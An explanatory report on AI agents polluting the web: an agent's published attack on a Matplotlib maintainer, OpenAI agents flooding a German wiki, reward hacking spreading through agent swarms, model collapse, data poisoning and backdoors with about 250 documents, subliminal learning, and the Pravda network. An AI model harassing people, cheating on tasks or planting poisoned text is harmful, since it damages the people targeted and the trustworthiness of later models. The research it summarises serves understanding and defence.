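In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it because the project wanted human contributors to stand behind the code they submit. The agent then published a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice against AI and speculated that he was insecure about his position. Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

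The operator later came forward anonymously. They said the agent was a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software, and that it worked with very little supervision. They denied telling it to write the attack and said they had not read the post before it went up. They also released the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down.

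If this account is true, the agent chose its target and its words by itself, although a person had given it a combative character and a place to publish. In that case, the person did not order the attack, but it was not purely an accident either. Outsiders cannot check an anonymous person's claim about what they did not type, so the post is reasonable evidence that an agent can publish a personal attack with little prompting, but weaker evidence that this one had no prompting.

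A later case shows why the operator's account matters. After Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent, the agent published complaints about its treatment. Its owner, Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction. According to Gizmodo, he also admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, which makes the complaints closer to commissioned writing than to an AI system's own protest.

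Moltbook, a social network for AI agents laid out like Reddit, raised the same problem on a much larger scale. It attracted enormous attention when it appeared in early 2026. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, wrote that the conversation on the site came from agents "rather than people". Some posts speculated that agents should treat Claude as a god. Fortune (2026) mentioned a BBC report that agents seemed to be inventing a religion, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who at first called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". Fortune also asked whether it was all guerrilla marketing.

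Gizmodo later concluded that many Moltbook posts came from bots acting like people because their owners had told them to. Readers of the site can't see the owners' instructions, and a bot told to "look around and join in" could write a post that looks the same as one from a bot told to "write something alarming about humans". Owners also had an obvious motive to ask for strange posts, since these drew an audience. The DseWiki posts had no audience, and it is hard to think of a reason why anyone would order 17,000 notes about wages and cancer rates on a forgotten German wiki. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents wrote to the site.

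### What posted material does to other agents

Agents read the web as well as write on it, so one agent's posts can change what another does. In a small example from OpenAI's September disclosures, the company's agents had begun using an internal software store as a message board, and one of them found notes there from others that had given up on the same problem. It wrote "They concur impossible!", took this as significant evidence, and concluded that its own final answer would probably be incomplete too. That inference is sound only if the other agents reached their verdicts independently. If each had read the earlier notes before giving up, a dozen notes might be little more evidence than the first one alone.

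In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid systematically tested the spread of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. He ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. He preregistered the experiments, fixing the plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

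Vaid studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone. After seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% of them cheated too. Seeing the teammate's cheat rejected did little to stop them from cheating. Agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying is the more likely explanation, given the experiments in which agents saw a cheat, though the gap alone could reflect something else neighbours have in common, such as a task on which cheating is easy.

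These agents were looking at the work of teammates, and a stranger's message on a public site may influence agents less. The study also measured whether agents cheat, not whether they come to believe false statements. Still, the results fit what happened on DseWiki, where the posts included advice on cheating and agents used what others had left. If the finding that rejection hardly helps also holds on public sites, a moderator who deletes such advice within a day is still too late for agents that have already read it.

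### Who notices, and who cleans up

Nearly everything published in these cases was a by-product of some task. The agents on DseWiki needed a place to keep answers, and the model with the uploaded file needed a link. Even MJ Rathbun's attack began with an attempt to get code accepted. As far as anyone has found, none of the developers' cases involved a plan to mislead the public. Hardin's argument that a small user of a commons has little reason for restraint applies here. An agent scored only on its answers loses nothing if it ruins a wiki, so even without hostility it has no reason to avoid doing so.

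Other people had to clean up. The person who runs DseWiki spent hours on it, according to Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts it and five of the other affected wikis. As of 9 September, OpenAI had not contacted him. Leitner did not want people to blame the AI and held "the people and organizations behind it" responsible. Wikimedia similarly complained that its volunteer editors and security staff have to find and undo whatever agents do. It was also worried by how much effort it had needed just to work out who was responsible, even though it has far more staff than a teacher running an old chemistry wiki.

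Discovery was also slow. DseWiki's moderator spotted the traffic in June, but 103 days passed between the first successful post and the public report. Somebody at OpenAI knew for the last 75 of those days, if the visits of 21 June were what they appear to be. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had also received an incident report from the company but would not say when. Wikimedia published its findings nearly five months after the outage in May. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after about two months, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). MJ Rathbun's post came to light quickly, but it named a living person, who had good reason to notice it.

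Even a developer with full access to its records may struggle to find every case. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it is searching 50 petabytes of its records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Outsiders can search only the traces that agents leave in public. The agents they have found so far reused the same phrases, gathered in the same places and, in many cases, had names that included their maker's name. None of the searches described here would have found an agent that left one ordinary-looking post on a busy forum.

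## Does training on machine-written text ruin later AI models?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and about a quarter of web pages now contain machine-written text, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Over several generations, this can cause model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and then quality. In experiments, collapse happens reliably when each generation learns only from the output of the one before. It mostly doesn't happen when developers keep the original text and add machine-written text to it, though the added text can still make a model worse.

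### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In what they call early collapse, a model begins to lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

The paper lists three sources of error, and the main one is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million new words. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from the new text, it cannot produce the word, and neither can any model after it. A common word is very unlikely to disappear in any one generation, but its frequency drifts over many generations,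 and if it ever reaches zero it stays there.

The other two errors come from fitting. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks. The training procedure may also favour some solutions over others. More data reduces sampling error but does not eliminate either of these. Each generation of models starts with the errors of the earlier ones and adds its own.

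Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast sampling alone removes words, using a model that learns only how often each word occurs. The number of rounds a word is likely to last is roughly proportional to its count in the original text. For a rare word in a large body of text, their formula gives these chances of survival:

| Times the word occurred originally | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
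|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A huge training set therefore protects common words for a very long time but does little for a word that appears once. Facts presumably behave similarly. A disease that only three web pages describe is a rare case even in an archive of trillions of words.

### A bell curve fitted to its own output

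The arithmetic is simplest for a bell curve, because a model has to learn only two numbers, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first model estimates both from M samples of a curve with variance σ². Each later model estimates them from M new samples drawn from the previous model's estimated curve.

The maximum-likelihood estimate picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After *t* rounds,

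expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^*t*

With 100 samples per round (M = 100), about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. With a million samples per round, 99.99% is left.

The 37% is an average raised by a few lucky runs. By the same arithmetic, half of all runs keep less than about 13%.

Statisticians can correct the variance estimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance at its original value in every round. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%, so the variance in a typical run shrinks. With M = 100, half of the corrected runs keep less than about 36% of their original variance after 100 rounds.

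Suresh and colleagues showed that the time a bell curve takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. They concluded that collapse is slow when there are many samples, at least in models this simple.

### What happened to a language model

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model published by Meta, for their language-model tests. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. A score of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words each time.

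They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They repeated this for several generations. A perfect model would have reproduced the original text.

Later models did worse. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of that many points. Either way, the models remained much better than the original 115, because they had kept some of what the first one learned. Their output became less varied, with more and more text that the first model would have rated as very likely, but it also contained new errors that the first model would almost never have produced.

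One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model's continuation was already poor, since it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. By generation 9, the continuation was about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

In a second version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the two versions aren't perfectly comparable, but the result suggests that keeping a modest amount of the original text prevents much of the decline.

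The main experiment was also harsh because its models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking words at random according to their probabilities. This removes unlikely text in every generation, beyond what is lost by chance. A model that picks words at random in the usual way should lose rare cases more slowly.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

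The main objection is that older web data remains available when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the previous training data with each generation's output, as most earlier work had done, and adding that output to all the earlier data.

Researchers trained small language models, with between 9 million and 125 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on held-out stories grew with each generation, and by the eighth, a model wrote of "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the result shows the value of keeping the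 original data even when that data is machine-written.

The models in the second group also had more data to learn from, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by giving replacement-only models an equally large and growing set of new stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly. Error also rose faster when the models chose their most likely words more often, which fits the suspicion that beam search made Shumailov's results worse.

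Adding data worked better for some models than for others. It kept the error roughly constant in a model that generates the shapes of molecules. In a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly, and the later faces no longer had glasses or accessories. This loss resembles early collapse, even though the overall quality held up.

Linear regression shows why the two policies differ. A linear model predicts a number from *d* inputs, for example a house's price from its size and age. The first generation learns from T real examples, whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces T new outcomes with the same amount of noise for the next generation, and so on. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had earlier calculated the error of the *n*th generation when each batch replaces the last:

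error when replacing = σ²*d* / (T − *d* − 1) × *n*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that when each batch joins the earlier ones, the error is instead

error when adding = σ²*d* / (T − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Both formulas measure error on new real data, beyond the noise that no model could predict. They assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and T of at least *d* + 2. The first factor, σ²*d* / (T − *d* − 1), is the error of the first generation. Replacing the data adds that much error again with each generation. When new data is added instead, the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the training data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much, and the squared error grows by 1/*i*² of the first generation's error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

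The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's error. The middle column covers training where purely machine-made data replaces the old data, with a larger set each generation.

| Generation | Replace with the same amount | Replace with a growing amount | Add to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The bell curve behaves the same way. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) fitted each new curve to all the samples so far. With M samples per round and an original variance of σ², the expected variance never falls below σ² × sin(π/√M) / (π/√M). For M = 100, that is 98.4% of the original, compared with the 37% left after 100 rounds of replacement. They also retrained larger language models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 to 27 billion adjustable numbers, for ten generations. The models collapsed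 when new data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

A developer may lack the resources to train on all the accumulated data. Kazdan and colleagues also tried training each generation on a fixed number of examples randomly drawn from the growing pool. The error was between those of the other two policies. It usually levelled off, but at a higher value than when they trained on all the data.

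### Avoiding collapse can still be expensive

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. They found that collapse generally persists when models are trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight does not help unless this removes nearly all their influence. They also found that collapse is generally worse in bigger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

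Suppose researchers estimate people's average height, and 1% of the measurements come from a tape that reads 10 cm too high. Taking more measurements in the same proportions will reduce the random error, but the estimate will stay 0.1 cm too high. Dohmatob and colleagues count a lasting error of this kind as collapse, even if it is small.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without limit, so the two results can both be true. In the regression example, a model trained on one real batch and 99 machine-made ones has 1.63 times the error of a model trained on the real batch alone. If all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value. The model trained on mostly machine-made data has therefore avoided collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it, but it has collapsed under the other definition because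 the extra data made it worse.

There are other definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four phenomena that researchers have called model collapse, including output that narrows to a few types and output that becomes uniformly random. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the term for models that become useless. Headlines about whether collapse is inevitable therefore mean little without a definition of collapse.

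A more useful question for model builders is whether a given batch of machine-written text helps or hurts. Kazdan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. Some purely real sets beat mixed sets that contained ten times as many real examples. The finding comes from one kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so the 1,024 threshold may not apply to training a large model from scratch. It still shows that synthetic text can cancel the benefit of extra real data without causing anything like a collapse.

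### How much real data is enough?

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi found in *Lost in Retraining* (2025) that one real data point per round can be enough to prevent collapse, even with unlimited machine-made data in each round. In June 2026, the French science site Techno-Science.net reported the study's publication in *Physical Review Letters* and described the result as a surprisingly simple remedy in its article *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?*.

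The study covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone tosses it M times, makes a new coin whose chance of heads equals the frequency observed, and repeats the process with the new coin. The chance of heads drifts, with no tendency to return to 60%, until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there. It ends at 100% in 60% of runs.

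If every round also includes one fresh toss of the original coin, these real tosses keep pulling the frequency back from the extremes. One real toss among a million moves the estimate very little, but the random drift in one round is also very small. Over many rounds, the two effects are of similar size.

But a copy of a coin can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for the long-run behaviour of such models. Under this formula, a copy of a fair coin with one real toss per round is equally likely to have any frequency of heads. It never gets stuck on all heads or all tails, but at any given moment it is as likely to be near 5% heads as near 50%. With *m* real tosses per round, the formula implies that the copy is about as accurate as an ordinary estimate from 2*m* + 1 real tosses. With 100 real tosses per round, a copy of a fair coin is within about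 3.5 percentage points of 50% roughly two-thirds of the time.

In this model, accuracy depends on the number of real examples, and the machine-made ones add nothing. A language model learns about a vast number of separate things, and a human-written page about cookery does little to keep its chemistry accurate. So the "single example" in the news reports would at best mean one example in every generation for each thing a developer wants to preserve, and good accuracy would require many more.

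Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that they assumed classical statistics, while large neural networks work in a very different regime. Techno-Science.net describes tests on large commercial models as the next step. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, reports an upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data that depends on the task. Such a limit would make it risky to rely on a tiny amount of real data.

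In practice, developers seem to add new data to old rather than replace it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Growth alone is little evidence that models are safe from collapse, because a larger set of purely machine-made text would also degrade them, but the web still holds a great deal of older human writing. Kazdan and colleagues add that engineers filter training data heavily for quality, which none of their own experiments did. They consider collapse unlikely under these conditions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, are less committal, and say the severity depends on access to fresh, curated human data and on how developers manage their training data.

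Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, even as machine-written text spread across the web, so accidental pollution has not ruined them so far. It may still have made them worse than they would have been with cleaner data. Overall improvement is also weak evidence about the rare cases that would disappear first.

### Contamination among many models

All of these experiments follow a single line of models, from one generation to the next. On the web, many models learn from the same pages and add to them. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to this situation. It classes both models and bodies of training text as clean, contaminated or cleaned up. Contaminated models add text to the training data, and contaminated data affects the models trained on it.

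As with a disease, spread depends on the basic reproduction number R₀. If it is above 1, contamination settles at a lasting level, and if it is below 1, contamination dies out. Wang derives

R₀ = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

β_D is the monthly rate at which models contaminate data, and β_M is the rate at which data contaminates models. γ_D and γ_M are the rates at which people clean data and retrain models, and μ_D and μ_M are the rates at which data and models go out of use. The square root is there because a full cycle takes two steps, from model to data and back to a model.

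Wang's scenarios give an R₀ of 1.10 (optimistic), 2.62 (baseline) and 6.63 (pessimistic). In the baseline scenario, better detection alone would have to raise the cleaning rate γ_D from about 0.1 to 0.8 a month to bring R₀ below 1.

Wang calls the scenarios illustrative, and a good reason not to treat them as measurements is that they derive β_D from the growth of AI text online. That growth mostly reflects how much text people ask AI to write, and a model trained entirely on human writing would add to it just as fast. A steep rise in machine-written text therefore raises R₀ whether or not any defect passes from one model to another.

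Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small, old language model, are more direct evidence. In 192 runs, larger shares of machine-written training text led to worse predictions and less variety. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Wang also tested whether drawing the machine-written text from several models helps, since their errors might differ. When all the training text was machine-written, using several sources lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 2 points, a barely significant difference. When only half was machine-written, the benefit disappeared. Having many different AI systems therefore seems to offer little protection if their text all goes onto the same web.

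Something similar may happen to people. Jangjoo and colleagues suggest that their mathematics could apply to the evolution of cultures and to herding, in which people copy one another's choices instead of using their own information. Andrew Peterson's model of "knowledge collapse" is about people who rely on AI for knowledge. If AI answers are easier to get than other sources and favour the most common views, people who choose them stop encountering unusual views. Even a perfectly preserved archive would not prevent this, because fewer people would look for the rare knowledge in it.

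### When the pollution is deliberate

In nearly all of this research, each model imitates its training data as well as it can, and the harm comes from chance or from the model's limits. A small actor would find it hard to cause this damage on purpose. The damage depends on what share of a developer's training data is machine-written, so the actor would have to outproduce the commercial publishers who already fill much of the web. It would also degrade its own supply of training text, unless it had another source. Shumailov and colleagues expect a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected their data before machine-written text became common.

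An actor who chooses the text can do more harm with less of it. In the regression example, adding new data to old keeps the error low because the noise in each batch is random and partly cancels out. Suppose instead that someone shifts every machine-made batch by an amount *b* in the same direction. Keeping the old data slows the drift, since the *i*th batch moves the model by only *b*/*i*, but the total shift after *n* generations is *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows without limit. It reaches about 1.9*b* after 10 generations and 4.2*b* after 100, because each model is trained on the output of already shifted models and is then shifted again.

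In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic, regardless of who made them or why, so their result also applies to deliberate pollution. But like most work on collapse, it concerns a model's average error. A polluter may care about only one subject, such as a single drug or company. A model that gave the polluter's preferred answer on that subject and was right about everything else would score almost the same on the tests in these experiments as one trained on clean data. Producing such a model is the aim of data poisoning, which means planting text so that a model trained on it behaves as the planter wants.

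## Can a small amount of planted text steer what AI systems say?

Planted text can influence an AI system's answers if a developer trains a model on it or if the system looks it up while answering. In experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to plant one simple behaviour in a model during training, but changing a model's general quality or overall conduct took far more documents. Influencing the answers of a system that looks things up can take even less text, because a handful of pages may be most of what a search on an obscure subject returns.

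### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. These documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this hidden response to a trigger a backdoor.

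The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and larger models would require more. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, doubling the training text creates more places for planted documents to enter without making the attack harder. In that case, even a party that writes a tiny fraction of the web could do harm.

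Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters too. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, the planted documents are the only text containing it, even though they are a negligible share of all text, and no honest document contradicts them.

In their other tests, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also planted a backdoor while fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, so that it would answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

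These results have limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and mostly a nuisance, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text, would survive the safety training that follows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a behaviour planted in pretraining did survive later training on clean data, and more strongly in larger models, though the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

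### From the web into a model's opinions

An attacker would have to make far more than 250 attempts to get 250 documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page would reach the training data. At that rate, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most attempts fail because the page accepts no comments, so an attacker who chose sites carefully would need fewer. Making that many attempts would not be much of an obstacle for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DseWiki in four weeks without trying to influence any model.

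Graf and colleagues then tested whether planted comments could bias a model towards one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models on web text mixed with comments favouring one company, then checked how often the model rated new statements in that company's favour as more likely than the same statements with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the scores before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

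| Model | Stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | Before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters | After tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, a planted share of one part in 100,000 moved the larger model by 11 points. That share came to about 520,000 planted tokens, close to the amount in Souly's experiments. At the same share, the smaller model was trained on a twentieth as much planted text and moved by only 3 points, which again suggests that the amount of planted text matters more than its share.

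But tuning removed most of the effect in the larger model. The remaining 2 or 3 points may be due to chance, because Graf and colleagues used only 20 test statements for each pair of companies. A backdoor may survive later training better than an opinion does, because ordinary training examples never contain the trigger and so don't train the model to stop responding to it.

Making a model worse at everything is much harder for a small party. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a corrupted share ε and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

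Δ ≈ C × ε^*a*

where C and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Simple theory predicts that *a* should be 2. A fully trained model is at the bottom of a valley of error, where the ground is nearly flat, so a push proportional to ε raises the error by only about ε². Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and suggest that rare but very informative examples explain the difference. The exponent determines how quickly the damage shrinks, but for any positive *a* it shrinks towards zero with the polluter's share. A backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents offers no such protection.

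### Does text about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

The web is full of novels, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that models learn from this material how an AI is supposed to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most text about AI from one version's training data. They added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, to the data for two others, with AI systems behaving either badly or well in them.

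They then described situations to each model, such as a chance to make its successor secretly loyal to itself, and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. The planted documents covered only some of these situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the planted documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
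| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behaviour caused a modest increase in misaligned actions, and only in the situations they described. After the usual assistant and safety training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. But the increase lasted through this training when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining.

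The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover and persisted after later training. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on these documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text.

A small party could not easily copy this experiment, because 1% of the training text was about 5.5 billion tokens, or 13,000 times as much as Souly's 250 documents. Even the late additions used around 500 million tokens. The results are more relevant to developers, who choose their own training text, and to the combined effect of everything people publish about AI. They are also preliminary, because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a more capable model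 would do when it can act.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in work published in *Nature* in 2026. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in a similar way.

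Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found that it varies greatly. A version of the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary number lists, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher model that had been told to love Trump. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect across the traits they tested, and the French model Ministral showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. A content filter would struggle to catch such lists, since a simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

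*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* casts doubt on how often this would happen outside such experiments. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, the chance that a Qwen student named the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training, but only to 12.9% when they were missing. The question remains open because Cloud's strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

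*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer is weaker when the student and teacher are different models, and attributes this to the transfer's reliance on features specific to each model. This makes number lists a poor tool for influencing many developers' models through the web. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a new model on the output of a close relative, because harmless-looking data could pass a flaw from the older model to the newer one. Testing for that exact flaw may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can also pick up related traits.

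### When machine-written pages fill the search results

Planted text can reach an AI system's answer without training if the system retrieves it. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company NAVER tested how machine-written pages affect this process. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then added machine-written pages one at a time until each question had 20, which made up two-thirds of its pages.

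In one version of the experiment, a language model combined existing pages into polished articles, as a commercial content farm might. In the other, it wrote articles with plausible errors in place of facts. A language model used as a judge found correct information in 67% of the content-farm pages, 52% of the original pages and 38% of the misleading ones.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the top ten pages. One was BM25, an older method that uses less computation and scores pages by the words they share with the question. The other used a language model to rank the pages.

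| Machine-written share of all pages | Content-farm pages in top ten, BM25 | Content-farm pages in top ten, language model | Misleading pages in top ten, BM25 | Misleading pages in top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.1% |

Both methods favoured the content-farm pages, which made up a larger share of the top ten than of all pages. But the answers stayed about as accurate as before, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. The new pages were rewritten from the old ones and contained much of the same information, which helps explain why accuracy changed so little. However, the answers had less independent evidence behind them, which a reader who sees ten agreeing citations may not notice.

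The misleading pages were much less effective. BM25 retrieved some of them, but the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, a small drop given that chance alone typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.5 points.

These results do not show that retrieval is safe from a determined attacker. Yu and colleagues note that they used generic search-engine optimisation, not expert manipulation. Every question also came with ten pages that Google had ranked highly, so the misleading pages always competed with decent ones. The results may be quite different for questions on which nobody has published anything reliable.

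### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known large-scale attempt to influence chatbots. People run it with the help of AI tools. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to an audit text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This mismatch is one reason researchers suspect the articles are meant for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

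In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based network. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported far lower rates in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sources. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, also covers questions taken from NewsGuard's report. One of these, on whether Ukraine's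 president had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda sites.

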